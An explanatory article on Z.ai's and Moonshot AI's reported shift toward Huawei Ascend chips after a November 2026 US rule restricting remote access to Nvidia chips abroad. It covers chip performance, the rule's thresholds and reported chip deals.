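# Z.ai and Moonshot AI's move towards Huawei Ascend chips in November 2026

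## What does an AI lab use chips for, and what are Huawei's Ascend chips?

Z.ai and Moonshot AI are two Chinese companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. In November 2026 a US rule restricted Chinese companies' use of chips from the American company Nvidia in data centres abroad. Reports followed that the two labs were turning to processors made in China, chiefly the Ascend chips from Huawei, a telecommunications and electronics company. Whether the switch can work depends on whether the labs use the chips to build models or to run them, because the two tasks place different demands on a chip.

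Z.ai, a Beijing company called Zhipu until mid-2025, makes the GLM family of models. Verdict, a business news site, put Z.ai's funding in 2025 at more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) and reported that the company had filed preliminary papers for a stock listing. Z.ai announced that year that its GLM models were compatible with Ascend processors, so its dealings with Huawei began before the November rule.

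Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. The newest in the summer of 2026, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3也为国产AI芯片优化* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal ifeng. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. At one byte each, K3's parameters would fill 2,800 gigabytes (GB), far more than the memory of any single chip discussed here.

### From pre-training to inference

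An accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. To run a job quickly, the chip needs fast arithmetic, enough memory to store its share of the model, enough memory bandwidth to move those numbers to the arithmetic units in time, and fast links to the other chips on the job. When thousands of chips work together for weeks, how often they fail also matters. Most leading accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of very short wires.

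Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the simplest design, every parameter is used to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model instead divides much of its network into blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay loaded.

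Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters of one byte each, of which 32 billion are active for any given token. The model takes up 1,000 GB. Each active parameter requires about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so each token takes about 64 billion operations. A model of the same size without experts would need about 2 trillion.

**Pre-training** is the first and largest stage. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in a vast body of text, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the errors. Learning from a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as just processing it, because the chips must also calculate how each parameter should change. Training the invented model on 20 trillion tokens would take about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Assuming that chips with a peak rate of 1 PFLOPS (10¹⁵ operations a second) achieve 30 per cent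 of that peak, one chip would need about 400 years to do this, while 10,000 would need about two weeks.

The speed of arithmetic is therefore the first limit on pre-training, followed closely by the speed of the links between chips, because the chips must constantly exchange intermediate results and parameter adjustments. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in computing, points out that this communication overhead grows once a job spans tens of thousands of chips, leaving arithmetic units idle while they wait for data.

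Reliability is the less obvious problem. If each chip fails on average once in five years, a group of ten thousand will have a failure every four or five hours, or about eighty during the two-week run. Labs save copies of the half-trained model, called checkpoints, and restart from the latest one after a failure. They still lose the work done since that checkpoint, plus the time it takes to restart the whole group.

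**Post-training** turns the raw predictor into a usable model. Huawei's *AI Full Stack Redefined* (2026), a set of presentation slides, lists two methods, fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and the training software makes better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, the same work as serving users, and for long tasks it can take up most of the training time. Reinforcement learning therefore needs chips that are good at both training and inference. It also adds traffic to the links between chips, which must carry the updated parameters to the chips that generate the next round of attempts.

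**Inference** means running the finished model to answer requests. The chips first read the whole prompt at once, a phase called prefill, and then produce the answer one token at a time, a phase called decode. During prefill the model stores intermediate results for every prompt token in the key-value cache, and it adds to the cache during decode. Without the cache, the chips would have to reprocess the entire conversation for each new token, but using it means reading it from memory each time, along with the active parameters.

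If a user sends the invented model a prompt of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, prefill takes 6.4 seconds of computing at the peak rate of a 1 PFLOPS chip. This assumes that a single chip could hold the model, and it leaves out the extra arithmetic that long prompts require. Reading all 1,000 GB of parameters once takes a quarter of a second if the memory delivers 4 terabytes a second (TB/s), and about 0.6 seconds at 1.6 TB/s. Both are much shorter than the 6.4 seconds of arithmetic, so the slower memory hardly affects how long prefill takes.

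In decode, by contrast, reading memory takes much longer than arithmetic. The arithmetic for one new token takes 0.06 milliseconds, but the chip must first read 32 GB of active parameters and, if the cache takes up 50 kilobytes per token, another 5 GB of cache. That takes about 9 milliseconds at 4 TB/s, which gives the user at most 108 tokens a second, and about 23 milliseconds at 1.6 TB/s, which gives at most 43. At either speed, the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

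Operators recover much of that waste by decoding for many users together, so that the chips read each parameter once for several conversations. This works less well for the cache, because each conversation has its own. A hundred conversations of this length would need 500 GB of cache, half as much memory as the model. Memory bandwidth usually limits decoding speed, and memory capacity limits how many users can share the chips.

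### The Ascend line

Huawei launched the Ascend 910 in 2019, but the versions that matter here begin with the 910B. Its successor, the 910C, joins two 910Bs in one package and went into mass production in early 2025, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). Huawei sells the 910C in groups of up to 384 that work as one machine, called SuperPoDs. It had installed more than 300 SuperPoDs by September 2025, according to Xu's keynote speech at the company's annual conference, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025).

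Huawei's next generation, the 950, comes in two versions with the same processor silicon but different memory. Xu presented the 950PR, which has a cheaper memory called HiBL 1.0, as the chip for prefill and for the recommendation systems used by shops and social media. The 950DT has a faster memory, HiZQ 2.0, and is meant for decode and training.

Xu defended the split on cost, arguing that customers should not have to pay for bandwidth that prefill barely needs. Epoch AI adds that HBM was in short supply. At the start of 2026 CXMT, China's largest memory maker, could produce very little HBM but plenty of slower memory, and the 950PR let Huawei ship chips anyway. Huawei describes the 950PR's memory, HiBL 1.0, as a form of HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is probably closer to LPDDR, an ordinary low-power memory, partly because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the processor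 for HBM. The 950PR is newer than the 910C but has only half its memory bandwidth, which makes it worse for decode.

The table gives peak figures. The announced figures for the 950 series come from Xu, except for the 950PR's memory. That figure, the 910C's link speed and the figures for Nvidia's B300 come from Epoch AI. The other 910C figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. Two rows give per-chip figures for the 950DT based on Huawei's product pages, with the totals for its 64-chip Atlas 950 cabinet and eight-chip Atlas 650E server divided by the number of chips. Link speeds count one direction only, whereas manufacturers often add both directions, which doubles the number.

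| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | 8-bit arithmetic | 4-bit arithmetic | Links, one way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | whole numbers only (INT8) | not supported | 0.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR, as announced | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 1 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 1.0 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT, as announced | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 1 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 1.0 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT in the Atlas 950 cabinet | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 0.92 PFLOPS | 1.78 PFLOPS | 0.84 TB/s |
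| Ascend 950DT in the Atlas 650E server | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 0.80 PFLOPS | 1.56 PFLOPS | 0.39 TB/s (0.84 with two servers joined) |
| Nvidia B300 | – | 8 TB/s | – | 13.5 PFLOPS | 0.9 TB/s |

The columns for 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic refer to how many bits are used to store each number the chip multiplies. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise, but they take less memory and the chip can multiply more of them per second. The 910C doesn't support FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that can represent both very large and very small values. Huawei added it with the 950.

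The product pages list lower specifications than the keynote did. The largest difference is in memory, with both pages listing 96 GB per chip instead of 144. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would need at least thirty of these chips before storing any user's cache, compared with twenty of the version Xu announced. Huawei's accelerator card with the 950PR also has less memory than announced, at most 112 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026). The SuperPoD is smaller too, at least for now. Xu promised up to 8,192 chips in one system, but Huawei's page for the Atlas 950 gives a maximum of 1,024.

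Huawei's 950DT trails Nvidia's chips by more in arithmetic speed than in memory bandwidth. According to Epoch AI's comparison, it has about half the 8-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and roughly the same memory bandwidth. Compared with the newer B300, it has less than a sixth of the 4-bit arithmetic speed but half the memory bandwidth. The gap should therefore slow pre-training and prefill the most, because arithmetic limits their speed, and decode the least.

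The equal link speeds in the table overstate Huawei's performance relative to Nvidia's. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data to one another at full speed at the same time. Epoch AI explains that Huawei's figure for its largest systems is the rate at which a chip can send data into a shared network, where congestion may slow traffic between distant chips. Huawei compensates by building larger systems. A job too big for Nvidia's rack would have to use a much slower network between racks, but it can stay inside a SuperPoD.

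None of these numbers comes from running a model on the chips. For example, the ifeng article's headline says the 950DT outperforms the B300, but according to the text, an internet user calculated this from specifications, and the advantage is in tokens per watt.

The 950DT, the Ascend chip intended for training, had also barely entered service in the month of the US rule. Huawei Cloud, Huawei's computing-rental arm, planned to open a service on Ascend 950 clusters in China on 30 September 2026 and in other countries on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). The first cluster of 950DTs in China began work only in mid-November, and its owners built it for customers overseas, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), citing the *South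 China Morning Post*.

A lab that changes chips must also change software. CUDA is Nvidia's platform of drivers, libraries and programming tools. Huawei's counterpart for Ascend is CANN, which has similar layers, according to the consultancy Forrester. Most AI code relies on CUDA and on kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation. Engineers tune kernels to a particular chip, so a lab that leaves Nvidia has to replace or adapt much of the software that makes its models run fast.

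## Which routes to Nvidia chips did the United States close in November 2026?

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them. US export rules controlled who received the chips but did not generally cover computing time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the branch of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, concluded in 2009 that its rules did not apply to selling cloud computing. It confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore import Nvidia chips and sell time on them to a lab in Beijing, an arrangement known as remote access. However, in May 2025 BIS warned cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer was training a model for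 military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted this route with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule filed on 16 November and in effect since 19 November. The rule applies before BIS has considered public comments, which it is accepting until 19 January 2027. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce relied on a 2018 law to issue the rule without prior notice.

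### Renting chips abroad

The new section 744.24 of BIS's regulations still controls shipments of chips, but whether a shipment needs a licence now depends on who will use the chips remotely. BIS did not redefine cloud computing as an export. Much of the detail below comes from *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

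The section covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, along with servers that contain them. TPP, the export-control measure of a chip's speed, is its peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The section also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they have at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) gives both limits.

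An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge", at the time of the sale, that the chips will go to a data centre serving certain customers. Under US export law, knowledge includes being aware that this is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoided finding out. BIS expects exporters and data centres to investigate who owns their customers.

These customers are companies with headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. A company also counts if its ultimate parent has its headquarters there, so Moonshot AI could not avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule applies to data centres "wherever located", although Johnson describes the new restrictions as applying to data centres in embargoed countries.

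The licence requirement applies when a data centre provides these customers with "significant" computing power, which BIS sets at more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An operator can't avoid the requirement by dividing a cluster between several buildings, because the limit also covers linked data centres, which pool their machines over a network, shift work between one another and copy each other's data so that they function as one.

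The rule covers almost any use of the chips, exempting only commercial recommender systems. BIS wrote it mainly with training in mind, but its explanation also mentions running advanced models. Above the threshold, a data centre would need a licence whether it was training Kimi or GLM or serving them to users.

The section also covers data centres that take on Chinese customers later. Suppose a Thai company imports chips for local banks and then finds a Chinese lab willing to pay more. It needs a licence for the change of use before it provides that lab with more than 12,000,000 TPP. The company holding the chips needs this licence even if it had no part in the original export.

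Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". That penalty affects new deliveries rather than chips already installed, which suggests that BIS has limited power under a rule about shipments, since there may be no new transfer to forbid once the chips have arrived and the service has begun. A Chinese lab with a running contract therefore did not automatically lose access to its chips on 19 November. BIS will review licence applications case by case, so in principle some companies could still use this route after February.

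### How much computing the threshold allows

Nvidia's recent B200 chip has a peak rate of 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 4,500 × 8 = 36,000. Dividing 12,000,000 by 36,000 gives 333.3, so a data centre can provide up to 333 of these chips to Chinese customers without a licence. That is about 42 eight-chip servers.

| Nvidia chip | Peak rate, trillions of operations a second | TPP | Most chips without a licence |
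|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 15,832 | 757 |
| B200 | 4,500 (8-bit) | 36,000 | 333 |
| B300 | 13,500 (4-bit) | 54,000 | 222 |

The rates for the H200 and B200 come from Nvidia, and the B300's is the Epoch AI figure from the earlier table. They exclude the doubled rates Nvidia advertises for tables of numbers with many zeros, which the regulations do not count. The H200's TPP is consistent with an older equivalence in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, which treats 790,000,000 TPP as roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 TPP each.

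If a chip can calculate in several formats, the regulations use the one that gives the highest TPP. For the B300 that is 4-bit arithmetic, which labs use mostly for inference. Its 8-bit speed is about the same as the B200's, so a lab that trains in 8-bit numbers would get a third less computing from B300s than from B200s in a data centre that stays under the threshold.

This is a tiny cluster by the standards of the leading labs. Elon Musk's xAI opened its Colossus data centre in 2024 with 100,000 H100s, which have the same TPP as H200s, so the threshold is less than 1 per cent of Colossus's initial total. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a 2025 regulation that the US never enforced and has now formally withdrawn, some companies could have bought the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips through 2027. At 15,800 TPP per chip, that allocation was about 420 times the new threshold. BIS considered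 even this a generation behind what the most advanced models would require, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

Still, 333 B200s could pre-train the hypothetical 1-trillion-parameter model, which takes 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, in about 14 weeks at 30 per cent of their peak 8-bit rate. That might be enough for one run of a mid-sized model. A frontier lab needs much more computing power, because it also needs it for experiments, failed runs and reinforcement learning.

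The allowance is more useful for inference. The 333 chips have 180 GB of memory each, or about 60,000 GB in total. That is enough to hold 21 copies of Kimi K3 at one byte per parameter, or about ten if half the memory is used for users' caches.

A lab could also try to rent 333 chips in each of several unconnected data centres. This would do little for pre-training, where the chips must constantly exchange data, but inference is easy to divide because each request can go to a different site. Whether the rules allow this largely depends on how strictly BIS interprets "linked". Morrison Foerster suggest that operators consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest, and that the industry comment on how BIS adds up the total.

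The preamble to the rule also leaves unclear whether each customer has its own allowance or all Chinese customers share one. It refers to computing power for "an entity" with its headquarters in a listed country, which could support the first reading. Morrison Foerster describe the threshold in terms of "companies", which could support the second. A data centre that rented 200 B200s to Z.ai and another 200 to Moonshot would be below the threshold on the first reading and above it on the second.

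### Were the earlier rentals legal?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes section 744.24 as "a logical extension of existing controls". Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, even outside China. BIS (2026) restated this requirement in guidance dated 31 May.

It clearly applies to a Chinese company that buys chips for its own data centre in Malaysia. Its application is less clear when a Malaysian company buys the chips, keeps them and rents them to a Chinese lab. If those chips were "for" the lab, the original sale may already have needed a licence. If they were for the Malaysian company, the sale was legal and the rental fell under BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions.

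Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable". The dispute is probably partly about the word "for", since both the May guidance and the rule rely on it. Wiley takes a view that favours the operators, stating that before this rule, export controls did not bar data centres from offering remote access to places where shipping the chips would require a licence.

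BIS wrote in its May guidance that "bona fide operators" of data centres who otherwise followed the regulations did not have to stop using their chips "until further notice". The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that BIS had not defined a bona fide operator. It was therefore unclear which operators could keep using their chips. This could make the 90-day deadline awkward for them, because applying for a licence to continue an existing service draws attention to chips that BIS may think they should never have received.

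### Five more countries, and chips that go missing

Section 744.24 applies only if the seller knows, or ought to know, who the final customer is. BIS now also requires a licence, regardless of what the seller knows, to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It considers the risk of diversion, where chips are passed on to someone not allowed to have them, higher than normal in these countries. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and under the rule governments that tolerate evasion could face measures including import restrictions.

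Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Microsoft, for example, could keep importing chips for its own data centres in Malaysia. It would still need a licence under section 744.24 for chips it planned to rent to Chinese labs above the threshold.

American officials were already worried about some of these countries. Baker Botts' *Post Recission Forecasting the Trajectory of the New U.S. AI Chip Policy* describes closer scrutiny of Malaysia and Thailand after surges in chip shipments and heavy investment in data centres there.

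In November, Washington's attention was on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the suspicion that Megaspeed also diverted Nvidia chips into China. The US Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Singapore's government has confirmed an investigation into possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. The suspicions remain unproven, and the US Justice Department is leading a criminal inquiry.

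Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive the week before the rule, after scrutiny of his ties to the Chinese businesswoman who used to run Megaspeed. That week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against the company. This may explain why the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, even though the bureau is part of Commerce.

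Taking controlled chips into China without a licence was already illegal long before November. The rule now lets BIS examine most buyers in the five countries before the chips leave, but smugglers can still use other countries or lie on the application.

### Buying from Nvidia directly

The US had meanwhile made direct purchases easier, at least for older chips. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25 per cent fee to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. BIS now reviews such sales case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. One condition caps the volume going to China at 50 per cent of what the manufacturer ships to American customers.

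To qualify, a chip needs a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The H200 meets both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB a second. The B200 and B300 far exceed the TPP limit.

The easier policy covers only exports to buyers in China and Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same chips for a subsidiary elsewhere, BIS still presumes that it will refuse a licence, according to a legal alert on JD Supra. A Chinese lab therefore had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Beijing than in Singapore. Until the November rule, it could avoid that problem by renting chips instead.

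Z.ai faces a further obstacle because BIS added it, under its former name Zhipu, and several of its subsidiaries to the Entity List of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions in January 2025. In the *Federal Register*, BIS accused them of advancing China's military modernisation through AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. Suppliers, whether American or not, need a licence to provide the listed companies with anything subject to US export rules, not just advanced chips, and BIS refuses these licences by default. A licence to sell H200s to Z.ai would therefore be very hard to get, even if BIS might approve the same sale to another Chinese lab.

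The listing did not in itself stop Z.ai from renting chips, because under the reasoning of the 2009 and 2014 opinions, a data centre that sold Z.ai computing time was not exporting anything to it. The November rule therefore matters more to Z.ai than to a lab that can still apply to buy chips.

Chinese buyers also need more than an American licence, because their own government has discouraged purchases from Nvidia. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another such chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had ordered data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. The summons was public,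 but both news reports relied on unnamed sources.

Beijing's treatment of the H200 was less consistent. In January 2026 Reuters reported that customs officers had instructions not to let the chip in, and later that month that the government had approved a first batch. When Nvidia presented its results in February 2026, its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that the US had approved small amounts of H200s for Chinese customers, but that Nvidia had not yet earned any revenue from them. She did not know whether China would allow them in.

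### The American position on Ascend chips

The US also objects to the use of advanced Chinese chips. On 13 May 2025 BIS issued guidance naming Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS reasoned that the makers had probably used American software or technology, or equipment based on it, to design or produce these chips without the licence they needed. Under General Prohibition 10, nobody may buy, use, transport or service an item they know was involved in such a violation. BIS warned of penalties including prison, fines and the loss of export privileges. It made an exception for people who obtain a chip only to analyse it.

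The first version of BIS's press release went further, stating that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. BIS soon replaced this with a warning about the risks of using them. The guidance still applied to conduct outside the US.

The guidance does not name the 950 series, which Huawei had not yet announced. By the announced figures, a 950DT performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. This gives it a TPP of 8,000, above the 4,800 at which US controls begin, so the same reasoning seems to apply.

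The practical threat to Z.ai and Moonshot is limited. Both are in Beijing, where American officials cannot easily enforce the prohibition, and Z.ai is already on the Entity List. In May 2025, China's Commerce Ministry also responded to the guidance by warning that anyone who helped carry it out might be breaking Chinese law. Companies outside China have more reason to worry, including the overseas customers the first 950DT cluster was built for.

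## What was reported about Z.ai and Moonshot, and how firm is it?

On 26 November 2026, a week after the US rule took effect, Reuters reported that Z.ai and Moonshot were struggling to keep their next large models on schedule. Its sources said this was because the labs were losing access to Nvidia chips abroad and because OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developers of ChatGPT and Claude, had made their models harder to distil. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Reuters also reported that Moonshot planned to approach Chinese chipmakers.

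All of this came from people Reuters did not name. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two of them described the delay at Z.ai and that a person familiar with Moonshot described the effect of the distillation safeguards. Neither lab answered Reuters's request for comment, according to *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳, 2026), a summary for a Taiwanese news site.

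The Information, an American technology news site, described the same squeeze in an article about the "dire future" of Chinese AI companies. Parekh (2026), summarising the article in the newsletter essay *AI*, writes that Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China. One researcher at a leading Chinese technology company told The Information that he and many colleagues were thinking of giving up AI training. Also on 26 November, the *New York Times* described Huawei as central to China's AI push. That is a judgement about a whole industry, and it could be true whether or not these two labs have ordered Huawei chips.

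### Where Moonshot's Nvidia chips came from

陳 reports that Moonshot rents the computing it trains on and looks to foreign suppliers first. Semafor's *chinese tech grapples with compute shortage*, citing The Information, reports that Moonshot combined capacity from several cloud companies for Kimi K3, which it released on 17 July 2026. Clusters in different places are poorly suited to a single pre-training run, so Moonshot more likely used them for separate jobs, such as experiments and reinforcement learning.

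Cornelißen (2026) writes in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for K3, and Parekh writes that they played a vital role. Both are repeating The Information, so they count as one piece of evidence.

American officials made a more serious accusation. According to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026), Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X on 22 July that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 and had also used GB300s in Thailand, possibly to train its models. (The GB300 combines B300 chips with a general-purpose processor.) Other accounts were firmer. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that the official claimed Moonshot used banned chips to build K3, and adds that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

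Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, attributes two claims to the US government, that Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and that it rented time on foreign clouds. Blackwell is the Nvidia generation that includes the B200 and B300. Bringing these chips into China without a licence was illegal, but renting them in Thailand may well have been legal in July, before the new rule.

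BIS still had a formal investigation open that month into whether Moonshot and other Chinese companies were getting advanced American chips, according to Schwartz in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*. An administration official said talks about adding Moonshot to the Entity List, which already included Z.ai, were preliminary.

In November Bloomberg reported on financing documents that seem to show that some of these chips are in China. The documents describe an August deal for Moonshot to rent 32 Super Micro servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, a computing hub in western China (Stan 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). The price was 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), or about $2 million a server, which Bloomberg estimates is roughly 350 per cent above the going rate in the US.

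The servers belonged to Lingmeixin, a Beijing company that describes itself on its website as a distributor of DJI drones. It had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. It borrowed 200 million yuan from a Beijing bank to pay for them, using the servers and the Moonshot contract as security.

Moonshot disputes the documents. It says it has no business relationship with the owner and neither took part in the financing nor approved it. Nvidia and Super Micro also denied dealing with the companies involved. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot, which could mean that someone corrected a false entry or removed a true one. Lingmeixin had a motive to invent or exaggerate the contract, since a well-known customer made its loan look safer. But the high price is about what one would expect for chips that can't be sold to China without a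 licence, and B300 servers were already selling there at a premium.

Even if the deal was real, it cannot explain how Moonshot trained K3, which came out in July. The deal was also small. Servers of this kind usually hold eight chips, so 32 would hold 256, only slightly more than the 222 B300s that a foreign data centre may now provide without a licence.

A larger deal collapsed because of the rule. In the week of the announcement, Moonshot scrapped a $150 million agreement for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*, which cites two sources. The number of chips is not public. Bloomberg's comparison implies an American price of about $450,000 for a server like those in Qingyang. At that price, and for a contract of the same length, $150 million would rent about 330 servers with some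 2,700 chips. The actual number of chips could be quite different, but the deal was almost certainly far above the threshold.

Parekh reports that Nvidia, on its own initiative, announced on 17 November that it was halting all sales to China. The *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had also asked its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. If that lasts, operators there will have few new chips to rent to anyone, including Chinese customers who stay below the threshold. Jensen Huang has since returned as Nvidia's chief executive, but the rule remains in place.

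### Europe and the Chinese chipmakers

Moonshot had begun looking for computing capacity in Europe before the rule appeared. In early November, CNBC reported that the company was in talks with at least one European data centre about renting clusters of 8,000 or more Nvidia chips. Moonshot wanted them mainly for inference but was also interested in training capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Dobler (2026), in *Moonshot AI sucht laut CNBC Blackwell-Rechenleistung in Europa*, also gives CNBC's figure as at least 8,000 Blackwell chips.

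The need for more inference computing was already clear by then. Two days after releasing K3, Moonshot had stopped accepting new subscribers so that existing ones would have enough computing, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称智谱建成大型AI数据中心* (2026).

By the arithmetic used earlier, a cluster of 8,000 B200s could also pre-train the hypothetical 1-trillion-parameter model in about four days. The cluster has 24 times as many chips as the rule allows without a licence, in Europe as elsewhere. European operators are treated less strictly than those in Indonesia and the other four listed countries, so they can still get chips fairly easily, but they cannot rent 8,000 B200s to Moonshot unless BIS agrees.

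Reuters's sources said later in the month that Moonshot was continuing its search for capacity in Europe, but the summaries differ on its progress. Constantin writes that it had stepped up its efforts to rent capacity, while 陳 writes that it had already rented more. Neither names a supplier or a contract, so it is safer to treat the search as unfinished.

For inference, Moonshot can also let another company run the model. In September it confirmed that Amazon's cloud would offer K3 in return for a share of the revenue, and Z.ai announced similar agreements with several large foreign cloud companies. AI钦天监 (2026) notes in *华为芯片接连突破，国产模型四处找货* that the partners supply the computing under Z.ai's agreements. The November rule limits computing provided to Chinese companies, and a cloud company serving K3 to its own customers is arguably not doing that, although the shared revenue makes this less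 clear. Nobody offers a comparable arrangement for training, and a lab would be unlikely to hand over an unfinished model anyway.

陳 reports that Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about using their chips for training. Constantin mentions the approach but not its purpose. Both describe only planned talks, and no one has reported an order. **No source shows Moonshot training a model on Ascend chips** or any other Chinese chip.

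Neither summary names Huawei as the company Moonshot would approach. Huawei is the most likely candidate, since the research firm Bernstein expects it to take more than half of China's AI chip market in 2026. But Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, also makes AI chips. It disclosed in March that its chip business, T-Head, had delivered 470,000 processors, and that it was using them on a large scale to train and run its own Qwen models. A report that Moonshot is turning to "Chinese chips" could therefore refer to Alibaba's.

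### Z.ai's late flagship

Z.ai already uses Chinese chips. In July Bloomberg reported that the company had completed a 1-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips and had begun operating part of it. A person familiar with the matter said that Z.ai had built or was running several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) calls the site one of the largest that any Chinese model developer has built.

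At full capacity the site can draw a gigawatt, enough for about 750,000 homes, but Z.ai had switched on only part of it. ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技) does not identify the chipmaker. Some of the chips are probably Ascends, but that is a guess based on Z.ai's earlier work with Huawei.

Four months later Z.ai missed the planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters. Cornelißen writes that the lab was now aiming for the end of the year. According to 陳, Z.ai had hoped to finish training the model and release it by then, which suggests training was still continuing in late November.

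On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4 to fill the gap. It can interpret images and handle a million tokens at once, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). Z.ai released it first to subscribers of the Coding Plan, its service for programmers. GLM-5.4 builds on an existing model with about 750 billion parameters, a quarter as many as GLM-5.5.

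Z.ai claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. The design is presumably what a member of Z.ai's operations team called the Loop Transformer, which the company had been scaling up for the previous three months. In general, a looped transformer sends each token through the same layers several times, so it gets more use out of the same parameters. This saves memory, but each extra pass requires more computation. When TechNode reported on the release, Z.ai had not yet published a full description of the model or any benchmark results, so there was little to check the claim against.

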